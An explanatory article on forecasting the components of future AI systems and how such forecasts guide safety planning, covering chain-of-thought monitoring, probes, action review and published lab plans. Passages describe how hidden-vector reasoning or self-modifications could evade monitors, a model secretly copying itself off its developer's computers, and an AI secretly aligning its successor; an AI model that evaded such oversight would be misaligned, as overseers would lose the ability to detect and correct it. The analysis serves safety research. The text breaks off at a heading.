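# Mechanistic forecasts of future AI architectures and how to produce them

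## What a mechanistic forecast of an AI architecture is

A mechanistic forecast of an AI architecture predicts which components a future AI system will have, how they will work together, and why developers will build it that way. "Architecture" here means the whole design of a system: its neural network, its training, the way it reasons when people use it, and the software around it. A component is any part of that design with its own function, such as a memory store or a step that reviews planned actions before the system carries them out. A trend forecast, the more familiar kind, extends a measured quantity such as a benchmark score without predicting what inside the system will produce it.

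Interest in mechanistic forecasts comes largely from alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who worked for 23 years in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain, has argued most explicitly for such forecasts. He wants to predict likely alignment failures in future systems early enough to prepare remedies. To make these predictions, forecasters need terms for a system's parts, and they take most of those terms from present systems.

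### The parts of a present system

Current AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. A language model is a network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), passes the vectors through its layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

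Most leading models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a relevance score for every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' information. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", this lets the vector for "it" take in information from "cup". Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the layer compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

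Some developers therefore build hybrid models, which mix full attention layers with layers that use less memory and computation by keeping a state of fixed size however long the text grows. Solar Open 2, a Korean language model, has three of these fixed-state layers for each full attention layer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model, which has room for a million tokens of text, needs about a quarter of the memory and computation that full attention in every layer would need. This is roughly the fraction one would expect if the full attention layers accounted for nearly all of the memory and computation.

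Many networks also contain expert layers. An expert layer has many small subnetworks in parallel, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters (the numbers set by training, chiefly weights) and uses 15 billion of them for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a newer open model that uses 23 billion of its 375 billion, which is also about 6 per cent. By its developers' own measurements, the newer model is the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most coding and agent benchmarks, so a model can use a small share of its parameters for each token and still be among the best open-weight models.

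Training is the second layer of the design. It belongs to the architecture because two networks with identical layers can behave quite differently after different training. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust its weights so that it predicts the text better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad, and the weights shift accordingly. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Solar Open 2's developers pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and later merged twelve specialist models into one. Once a model is in use, its weights ordinarily stay fixed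 until the developer trains it again. Continual learning means lasting learning by a system after deployment, whether in stored notes or in its weights.

The third layer is the reasoning a system does when someone uses it. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which models solve a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then justified each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The written steps are part of the computation, because each token becomes input for the next one, so the model can store intermediate results in the text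 and use them later. A system could instead carry its reasoning from step to step in the network's internal numbers, which is called hidden-vector reasoning, latent reasoning or "neuralese".

The fourth layer is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, stored notes, plans and checks. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. In each round, the scaffold sends the model the goal and the current state of the work, and the model writes an action, such as a command or a web search. The scaffold then executes the action, adds the result to the model's input and starts the next round. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also keep to-do lists, and their automatic modes include a simple review of actions before execution.

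The same function can often be implemented in more than one layer. An agent may store what it has learned in a text file, which is part of the scaffold, or in altered weights, which are part of the network. A forecast that future agents "will have memory" is incomplete until the forecaster picks one of these or gives a probability for each.

### The gears-level test

The standard for what makes a forecast mechanistic comes from the online forum LessWrong, where the term is "gears-level". It goes back to Valentine's essay *Gears in understanding* and to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Valentine describes an opaque box with a gear showing at each end. When someone turns the left gear, an onlooker can't tell which way the right gear will turn. If Joe peeks inside and says it will turn clockwise, the onlooker can only trust him or not. With the lid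 off, the onlooker can follow the chain of gears and work out the direction. If the answer contradicts Joe's, either Joe is wrong or the onlooker has misread the gears, no matter how many people agree with Joe.

Valentine offers three tests of whether a model has gears. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could one infer from that? How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is true but one of its variables is different? Could one work out a forgotten variable from the rest? Valentine is explicit that having gears is separate from being accurate, so a model may pass all three tests and still be wrong. This matters for AI forecasts because a detailed account of a system's parts can seem more credible than its evidence warrants.

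John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) makes the idea more precise by imagining a competition to predict the rotation of a wheel on one side of a gearbox from the rotation of a crank on the other. The winner is a statistical model fitted to hundreds of thousands of measurements, and it is very accurate. But a gearbox with three gears can behave identically to one with five, and the winning model doesn't distinguish them. Wentworth defines a gears-level model as one that makes falsifiable predictions about a system's internals, separate from its outward behaviour, so it could predict all of the behaviour correctly and still be proved wrong when someone opens the gearbox.

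Wentworth argues that the inside of a system matters even to someone who only cares about its behaviour, because conditions change. Someone might attach a motor that spins the crank faster than any hand did during the measurements, or flip a switch that nobody had touched before. His historical example is the Phillips curve, a negative correlation between unemployment and inflation that held through almost a century of economic data. Central banks pursued more inflation, which the correlation suggested would keep unemployment low, but people came to expect the inflation, and in the 1970s both figures were high for years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this from models of how individuals form expectations. Wentworth concedes that models without gears can predict very well where data are abundant and nobody tampers with the system. AI developers constantly and deliberately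 change their systems, which is a good reason to want gears, though Wentworth has also likened gears-level models to capital investments because they take a lot of work to build.

Writers on the forum disagree about whether the property comes in degrees. Valentine describes a spectrum, but Wentworth later argued that the distinction is binary, because even the first division of a black box into parts allows predictions that were impossible before. Forecasters can easily combine the two views. They can treat the language model as a black box and still make checkable claims about the memory store next to it, as long as they make clear which parts they are modeling mechanistically.

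Outsiders often cannot inspect the most advanced models, because developers publish little about how they build them, a gap the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes with concern. They can sometimes infer a system's internals from its behaviour instead. Wentworth points out that if the wheel's motion depends on how the crank moved earlier, the box must contain something with memory, such as a flywheel. A commenter on Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) reasoned in the same way about ChatGPT, after OpenAI had given it better access to a user's past conversations. Users found that it either knew a fact from an earlier session or did not, with nothing in between, and that it drew on only a few sessions at a time. This pattern fits software that looks up stored text. Changes to the model's weights would more plausibly have produced vague recall,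 with traces of many sessions at once. OpenAI may be doing something else, but the inference is a specific claim about internals that an engineer at the company could easily refute if it were wrong.

### One future system, forecast in different ways

Suppose someone wants to know what the leading AI agent will be like two years from now. One forecast concerns the length of task it can complete. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, expresses this as a time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. If the horizon is H now and doubles every D days, then after t days it will be H × 2^(t/D). Everything hangs on D. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and at 89 days since 2024. Over two years the slower rate multiplies the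 horizon by 13 and the faster one by nearly 300. (METR corrected some of the recent values downwards in March, by up to a fifth.)

A measured horizon outside the predicted range would refute this forecast, but no discovery about the agent's design could count against it. The curve also doesn't explain the speed-up or indicate when it might end. Herd raises a doubt that comes only from thinking about components, which is that the tasks METR measures may need little memory. If so, the trend could mislead about work that needs a lot. METR also considers its present tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can score a forecast of month-long tasks without a new test.

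The next forecast is that the agent will still be a transformer, which is close to a question on which researchers have made a public wager. This forecast is about the network's internal design, so how capable the agent is doesn't affect whether it comes true. It needs a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether it came true. In Solar Open 2, for example, three out of four attention layers use less compute than full attention. Whether that model counts as a transformer depends on whether the rule requires some full attention or mostly full attention, and a forecaster who leaves this open can claim success either way. Even a well-worded version is only half of a mechanistic forecast, because it names a component without deriving any behaviour from it. A chatbot that forgets each conversation and an agent that runs a business for a year could both be transformers.

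Herd's forecast goes further. He expects agents to store their own lessons from their work, because a developer does not want to pay for the same reasoning twice, and he expects some of those lessons to change what the agent's goals amount to in practice. His example is an agent with a trained commitment to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that "people" includes some AI systems, and stores the conclusion, it will apply the same commitment very differently from then on. The forecast has separate parts that can fail separately:

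- The leading agents might keep no lasting memory of their own making, either because they can do long tasks without it or because developers continue to decide what they learn. Then the component is missing.
- Agents might have such a memory and fill it with useful facts for months while their treatment of people stays the same. Then the component exists and the predicted interaction does not.

The second possibility can be tested before any such agent reaches the market. Herd proposes giving existing models one of the limited memory systems already available and observing which beliefs they form in text-based virtual environments. He sets no fixed threshold for a "shift" in goals, so someone would have to define one before the result could count for or against him. A failure would still be informative in Valentine's sense, because it would show which step in the argument was wrong, which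 a missed point on a trend line can't do.

Two agents with the same time horizon would be the same point on METR's chart, even if one stored its lessons in plain text files and the other stored them by changing its own weights. A supervisor could read and delete the first agent's lessons, but would have no comparably simple way to do so with the second agent's.

### Where alignment work starts

Herd uses the idea to sort alignment research by what researchers assume about the system they want to make safe. Many study existing models, test their failures and improve their training. This approach, called prosaic alignment, implicitly assumes that the AI that matters most will resemble today's. Others work on agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, which assumes nothing about the system's design, so its results should hold for any design. Herd instead proposes predicting the design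 of the first systems for which alignment is critical, and preparing for that design.

Each starting point has a weakness. Findings about present models may stop holding when developers add a component that changes behaviour, as stored lessons might. A fully general theory has to solve a harder problem than any particular system poses, and it cannot use the convenient properties of language models. A predicted design can be wrong, and the preparation based on it may then be wasted. Herd acknowledges that hardly anyone works purely from present models or purely from general theory, and he wants predicted designs to supplement both.

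Herd's forecast concerns what he calls takeover-capable AI, meaning AI able to take control of society from humans. He thinks the first such systems will probably (50 to 90 per cent) be language models extended with lasting memory, better judgement of their own errors and uncertainty, and better management of plans. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, predicts instead that AI closer to the brain's way of learning, with reinforcement learning at its core, will overtake language models. Herd considers this prediction plausible enough to be the main threat to his own. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an AI that secretly aligns a stronger successor to itself. Herd regards the scenario as the most visible example of this kind of work.

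## What safety planners need from such a forecast

Safety researchers have to choose which methods to develop before they know what kind of system they will have to make safe. A method can take years to develop, and many work only on systems with a particular feature. A design forecast, however accurate, is useful to a research team or a funder only if it leads them to a better choice than they would have made without it.

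### What each safety method needs from a design

| Safety method | What the design must provide | A change that would undermine the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning in text that people or other models can understand | Reasoning in the network's internal numbers |
| Testing before release | A system that stays the same after release | Lasting learning during use |
| Interpretability tools | The kind of network that researchers built the tools for | New types of layer, or new ways of passing information between steps |
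| Review of planned actions | A scaffold that holds each action back until the check is complete | Actions or self-modifications that bypass the scaffold |
| Training on judgements of good and bad behaviour | A system that learns from feedback | A system that learns very little |

Monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought depends on a limit of the transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, and that the model can send a result back to the early layers only by writing it out as a token and reading it again. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps, each building on the last, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. The paper, written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, says that many of the most severe harms,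 such as a model secretly copying itself off its developer's computers, would probably require reasoning that long. A network that feeds its internal numbers back into its early layers doesn't have this limit and might write nothing down. This is why *Think Fast* (2026) urges developers to track how well their models reason without a chain of thought.

Testing before release relies on the released system being the same as the tested one. Companies' safety policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Only the tests before deployment can keep a dangerous model from reaching users. These tests work reasonably well for current language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. But an agent that keeps learning may, after a month of work, differ from the agent the company tested.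 The company could test it again, but would have to retest every copy that had learned something different.

Interpretability tools help researchers work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. A tool that traces information through attention layers may have little to trace in other kinds of layer. Probes, which are among the simpler tools, can carry over to new designs. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a particular internal state, and they have to retrain it for each new network. In *Ulterior Motives* (2026), researchers trained probes on models that reason entirely in internal numbers, and the results indicate that the probes detected the unsafe internal state itself and did not just predict the output. Probes may therefore still work on a design whose chain of thought can't be read, and a team that expects such a design could start on them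 early.

Reviewing an agent's planned actions requires a point at which the agent has chosen an action but not yet taken it. In Herd's version, a separate copy of the model examines the agent's actions and plans before the scaffold executes them. The review could also cover what the agent is about to store in memory, if new memories pass through the scaffold. Herd thinks a highly intelligent model could probably get around such a check, and he recommends it only as one measure among several.

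Safety planners need a probability for each feature that their methods rely on, for the period in which the methods have to work. A forecast that leading models will still be transformers is of little use to them, because transformers don't appear in the table's middle column.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) comes close to asking for such a forecast. Schulz wants to use the chain of thought in a safety case, which is an organised argument that a system will probably not do catastrophic harm. For this to work, future systems must process and produce language, compute for longer than a single pass through the network, and leave traces of their computation that people can interpret as language, directly or through translation. He writes that his whole agenda "hinges" on reasoning models remaining the state of the art. That is far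 from certain, since by his count the previous kind of chatbot dominated only from November 2022 to December 2024. He therefore set up prediction markets, in which people bet on whether the leading systems will still be reasoning models.

Schulz's question is more useful to a planner because it covers the period when companies can no longer argue that their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is when the safety case has to hold. It also concerns the systems that companies actually build and deploy. A more capable design might go unused because developers judge it too hard to make safe, or because a government stops them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can read and, if they deploy one, explain the decision in the model's system card, the document that reports its properties and test results.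 A forecast that such an architecture is coming could prompt that discussion while developers can still choose differently.

### Planning for AI that resembles today's

Planners have mostly worked from assumptions about how future AI will be designed, and they differ in how much of the design they assume. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent, which he considered high enough to justify the work because prosaic AGI would be dangerous and nobody had an alignment method ready to use on it. He also thought prosaic AGI was more likely if AGI came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived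 within 15 years as if it arrived later.

Christiano didn't think researchers needed a detailed forecast for this. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on the network's architecture or training method, and even finding a plausible approach that worked for one version of those details would have been a big accomplishment. His position was reasonable when the proposals were mostly abstract, but it fits the methods in the table less well because researchers have since developed them for particular features of particular systems.

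Other writers reject the assumption that powerful AI will resemble present AI, so they interpret the evidence from present models differently. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models contain no hidden schemer pursuing its own goals, and concludes that they are not the kind of system that will become AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that when a language model's output forms part of a skilful plan, the explanation is almost always that a human would produce the same output in similar circumstances. In the brain-like AI he expects, the explanation would be that the AI itself wants to carry out the plan. A safety team that accepts his forecast has much less reason to be reassured by good behaviour in today's models.

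Holden Karnofsky, who was then deciding how to direct grants on AI risk, proposed "nearcasting" in 2022. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI, which would dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Karnofsky compared it to election models that estimate who would win if the vote were held today. A nearcast gives planners a concrete starting point, and they can then ask how the real future is likely to differ. It also focuses on the scenarios that leave the least time to react. If planners repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their conclusions change.

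In Karnofsky's own nearcast, a fictional company called Magma could develop transformative AI within about a year, and can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety. It trains its AI by rewarding behaviour that people approve of across many kinds of task. Karnofsky allowed for new network architectures that improve on the transformer, as long as the AI still learned by trial and error, so the scenario fixes the training method but leaves most of the design open. Two forecasters who later worked through the same scenario still disagreed widely about the risk, putting Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 25 and 56 per cent. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, but he thought people were doing too little nearcasting.

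*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defends at length the design assumption that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable. The paper defines this paradigm as one that includes tools and scaffolds and relies on growing computation and data, on learning and search to turn these into abilities, and on better algorithms to use them efficiently.

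If future systems learn from feedback, someone has to supply accurate feedback even when the system is more capable than its human overseers. The company therefore invests in using AI to help people judge AI, which it calls amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could implement quickly at any time. They therefore favour measures that fit easily into present training methods.

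Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could be false. Progress within the paradigm might stall, or a new paradigm might replace it. They cite growth in the inputs as evidence against a stall. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the amount needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. A study they rely on found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. They argue that existing investment makes a replacement less likely. Companies have bought chips and hired engineers for the present approach, and they have little incentive to fund an unproven one while the present one keeps working. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative that is close to competitive. They concede that if costs keep growing exponentially, so will the incentive to find something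 cheaper, but they expect most of the money to stay with the present approach.

A stall would do the plan little damage, since weaker AI would not need most of the protection. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the paper, finds their defence of the assumption strong and convincing but would prefer more uncertainty.

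For a planner, the assumption's breadth is a bigger problem than how confidently it is stated. Shah and colleagues give two examples of what would violate it: systems that make minimal use of learning, and computer emulations of human minds. A system that reasoned in hidden vectors, updated its own weights every night and used a new type of layer would still learn from large amounts of data and computation, so the first three methods in the table could fail even if the assumption held.

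Some parts of the DeepMind plan do depend on narrower predictions about components. Shah and colleagues leave goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns or reasons, to future work. One reason is that developers now give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning so that they can train networks in parallel, and reasoning strong enough to upset a model's goals may not appear "without significant architectural innovation". Shah and colleagues also defer work on the risks of AI systems editing their own weights, which they do not expect in the foreseeable future.

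Not every company has published a plan that outsiders could examine in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy*, a July 2025 review of AI companies' strategies, found no relevant documents from DeepSeek. In November, the institute reported that Anthropic regularly updated its research and planning but had no explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. Anthropic has described three possible futures that differ in how difficult alignment proves to be, but a planner would still need to know which designs each involves.

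Plans from 2026 also vary in the assumptions they state. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists its assumptions openly, but the first, that a responsible company is in the lead, is about institutions. *Parallax*, a proposal for controlling AI agents, states an assumption about architecture. The proposal applies to any system in which "a reasoning component proposes actions that an execution component carries out".

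### Putting a value on the forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate a forecast must be to be useful. Suppose design 1, an agent that reasons in text, has a probability of 0.6, and design 2, an agent that reasons in hidden vectors, has a probability of 0.4. A safety team has time for only one of three projects. Project A would build a monitor for chains of thought, project B would develop probes for hidden reasoning, and project C would improve the review of planned actions.

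| Project | Value under design 1 | Value under design 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a forecast the team should choose A, which is worth 6 on average. If it knew the design in advance, it would choose A under design 1 and B under design 2, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 3.2, which is the most any forecast could be worth to the team.

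Now suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever design is coming. Out of 100 such situations, design 1 is coming in 60. The forecast is right in 48 of those, so the team does A and gets 10. In the other 12, the team does B and gets 2. Design 2 is coming in the remaining 40. The team does B in 32 of those and gets 8, and in the other 8 it does A and gets nothing. The average is (480 + 24 + 256 + 0) / 100 = 7.6. In general, a team that follows a forecast with accuracy q gets 1.2 + 8q on average.

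| Accuracy of the forecast | Value if the team follows it | Gain over always choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.2 | −0.8 |

A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time is useless here. When it predicts design 2, the probability of design 2 rises only from 40 to 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent A and B are both worth 5, so the team gains nothing by switching. Someone who always predicted design 1 would also be right 60 per cent of the time. How accurate a forecast must be to be useful depends on the payoffs, so a planner can't judge it by its accuracy alone.

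Christiano argued that knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design, even if every possible design required a completely different approach. He reasoned that a researcher without a forecast can bet on the most likely design and will be right with that probability. If the probability is 0.6, the limit is about 1.67. In the example, perfect knowledge multiplies the value by 9.2 / 6, or 1.53, which is within the limit.

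Christiano's limit assumes that success is equally valuable under every design. Suppose design 1 has a 60 per cent chance and design 2 a 40 per cent chance, and there are two projects, one worth 10 only under design 1 and the other worth 15 only under design 2. Each project has an expected value of 6, and knowing the design in advance would double that to 12. A forecast can therefore be worth more than the limit suggests if the less likely design is the more dangerous one. A reader raised a different objection, that a whole field spreads its effort over several designs. If 40 per cent of researchers were preparing for design 2 and everyone learned that it was coming, the effort on it could grow by a factor of 2.5. Christiano replied that he had been thinking of the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. His limit therefore suits one researcher deciding what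 to do next better than it suits a funder supporting a whole field.

### Arguments for doing without a forecast

Some researchers would rather develop methods that work for any design. *Parallax* argues for checking an agent's actions rather than its reasoning. Methods that depend on how a system reasons need a redesign whenever the architecture changes, but a harmful action is harmful whatever produced it. If the general method in the example, project C, were worth 7 instead of 4 under both designs, it would be the best choice without a forecast. A forecast with 80 per cent accuracy would still raise the average from 7 to 7.88, because the team could do A when the forecast names design 1 and C when it names design 2. All forecasts would be worthless only if C were as good as A under design 1 and as good as B under design 2.

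No existing general method seems to be that good. Shah and colleagues considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready in time. The method in *Parallax* could be ready much sooner, but it needs a boundary between the part of the system that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. An agent that learned by adjusting its own weights might never submit those adjustments as proposed actions, so the check would miss them. Researchers who rely on a general method should still find out which features it implicitly requires and how likely those features are to last.

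A team can also avoid forecasting by waiting until the system exists. It would then know the design for certain, and Christiano granted that having the AI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient. In the example, a team that waits will choose the right project, worth 9.2 on average, but may not have time to finish it. Waiting is better than starting on A immediately if the team can still achieve more than 65 per cent of the project's value (6 / 9.2). To do better than a team with an 80 per cent accurate forecast, it must achieve more than 83 per cent (7.6 / 9.2).

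The time this requires depends on the gain in efficiency. If value grows in proportion to work, a project started now would take five years, and the team works three times as fast once the system exists, then the team that waits needs about 13 months to match the team that started on A and nearly 17 to match the team with the forecast. Karnofsky's fictional company could hold back its AI for 6 to 24 months, so waiting might succeed or fail under these assumptions.

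Herd wants developers to have remedies ready that they could realistically use even in a rush. He also thinks this kind of modelling may be hard to automate, in which case developers who rely on AI to speed up their research may neglect it just when they need it. Shah and colleagues worry that if AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could speed up until people have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which researchers must prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence of the abilities behind them.

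Many planners revise their priorities after a change has happened. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a list from the year before, partly because companies had since deployed more autonomous agents, and more capable ones. Yearly updates are sensible and take little effort, but they work badly when a safety method takes several years to develop and the new design reaches users within months.

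A wrong forecast, finally, can do harm by drawing scarce researchers to the wrong project. In the example, a team that trusts a forecast with only 50 per cent accuracy ends up with 5.2, which is less than it would have had by ignoring the forecast. Uncertainty about the accuracy isn't always a reason to ignore it, though. If the forecast might be right either 80 or 50 per cent of the time, following it pays on average as long as the chance of the higher figure is more than one in three. (The risk that a published forecast speeds up the design it describes is a separate cost.)

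The danger is greater for a whole field, because many teams may follow the same forecast and leave nobody prepared for the alternative. Herd wants his approach only to supplement other work, and he expects some of his conclusions to hold for other AI based on neural networks even if his preferred design turns out wrong. Karnofsky suggests separating the robust parts of a scenario from those too specific to bet on. He compares this to climate, where one can predict warming over decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. A planner might be fairly confident that agents will keep some lasting memory but much less confident about whether it will be in text files or in weights. Work on testing agents that change after release would be useful in either case, but a tool for reading and deleting stored notes would be useful only if the memory is in text files.

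## Finding the components that present systems lack

Anyone who predicts that agents will gain a lasting memory is comparing what present agents can do with what future ones will need to do. Gap analysis makes this comparison step by step:

1. Choose a target system and list the functions it needs. An agent that runs a six-month research project, for instance, has to plan experiments, notice when a result is wrong and remember what it has already tried.
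2. Measure present systems on each function separately, because a good average can hide a zero.
3. Decide which gaps developers could close by scaling, which means giving the same design more computation and data.
4. For each remaining gap, list the components that could fill it, including components in different layers of the system.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. A larger network might interpret last month's experiments better, but only if the results have been stored. A function probably needs a new component if performance on it stays at zero across generations of models, and probably doesn't if performance improves with each generation. Even when performance stays at zero, the component may already exist but work badly.

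### Where the list of functions comes from

Psychologists have drawn up lists of what human minds do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and working out which scores rise and fall together.

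| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests check, for example, whether a system can retell a story, repeat a sequence exactly after a delay, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the scores down further and lists zeros for both models on every kind of storage.

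Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI scaled up its models and also began training them to write out a chain of thought, which may explain much of the jump in reasoning and was arguably a new component. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from these scores that scaling raised seven of them and can't raise the one for storage. To isolate the effect of scaling, the forecaster would have to compare models that differ only in size and training data. The newer of these two models dates from 2025, so anyone who does a gap analysis in late 2026 should repeat the tests.

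Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on storage would get nine points for its speed, although it is doubtful whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also reports geometric means, which penalise low scores more heavily because they multiply the scores. GPT-5's working memory scores are 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for a mixture of these. Their ordinary average is 43.8, and the reported geometric mean is 1.9. A strict geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation presumably replaces zeros with a small number. A forecaster looking for missing components can go straight to the scores of zero.

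The theory behind these tests groups abilities by how people's scores vary, so it may miss functions that nearly all healthy adults perform well. Planning is only one item under reasoning, and noticing one's mistakes has no heading of its own. The closest item, avoiding made-up answers, is under retrieval, and both models scored zero on it.

Interviews with experts can turn up functions that a psychological theory leaves out. For *Deep Limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could lead to machines as capable as people. She collected 40 limitations and looked for the sources of disagreement, which included abstraction, generalisation and whether planning would emerge. Knowing where experts disagree is useful for step 3, because two experts may agree that present systems plan badly while one expects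 more training to fix it and the other thinks it needs a new mechanism. However, interviews record opinion at one moment, and Cremer published hers before ChatGPT existed.

A designer can instead start from a complete system and work out which parts it requires. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His blueprint has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from each possible action. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The last two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task. LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract features of a situation instead of every pixel, because most details are unpredictable and don't matter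 for the decision.

LeCun and his colleagues have since built some of these parts. V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned to predict abstract features from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. That version has perception, a world model and short-term planning, but no configurator. The 2022 paper left open how a configurator would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops world models.

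Unlike a list of abilities, a blueprint shows how the parts would interact, so it is close to a mechanistic forecast. But LeCun based his blueprint on the belief that predicting text can't produce good planning. If language models learn to plan well enough for the work that companies want from them, the problem he designed it to solve will no longer exist.

### Herd's three missing faculties

Herd also starts from human cognition, but he looks at brain systems rather than the test scores that Hendrycks and colleagues use. He considers a language model roughly comparable to the brain's language areas, though with more factual knowledge, and asks what the rest of the brain contributes when a person works independently for a long time. He identifies three faculties: persistent memory, which keeps skills, beliefs and experiences beyond a single session; metacognition, which he uses to mean noticing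 one's own uncertainty and errors; and executive function, which means managing plans and directing one's own thoughts.

In the comments on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd points out that people become able to do long tasks by learning general skills, such as checking that a step is finished or searching their memory for the plan when they lose their place, rather than by training on ever longer tasks. He thought that by 2025 reasoning models had picked up some of these skills but had mastered them only in fields where answers could be checked automatically during training.

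The three faculties depend on each other. An agent can't follow a plan for weeks if it forgets which steps it has completed. If it can't tell a sound conclusion from a mistake, it will store both. Herd looked at agent projects in 2025 and found that usable memory technology already existed, but agents were too incompetent to direct it, so developers still decided what the agents should learn.

Herd's probability of 50 to 90 per cent that the first takeover-capable AI will be such an extended language model covers systems that acquire the faculties through training as well as systems that get them from a scaffold. It therefore doesn't tell a safety planner whether the memory will be readable, which depends on the mechanism. (He made a similar forecast in 2023 that was largely wrong about speed and order.)

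### Why developers want agents to remember

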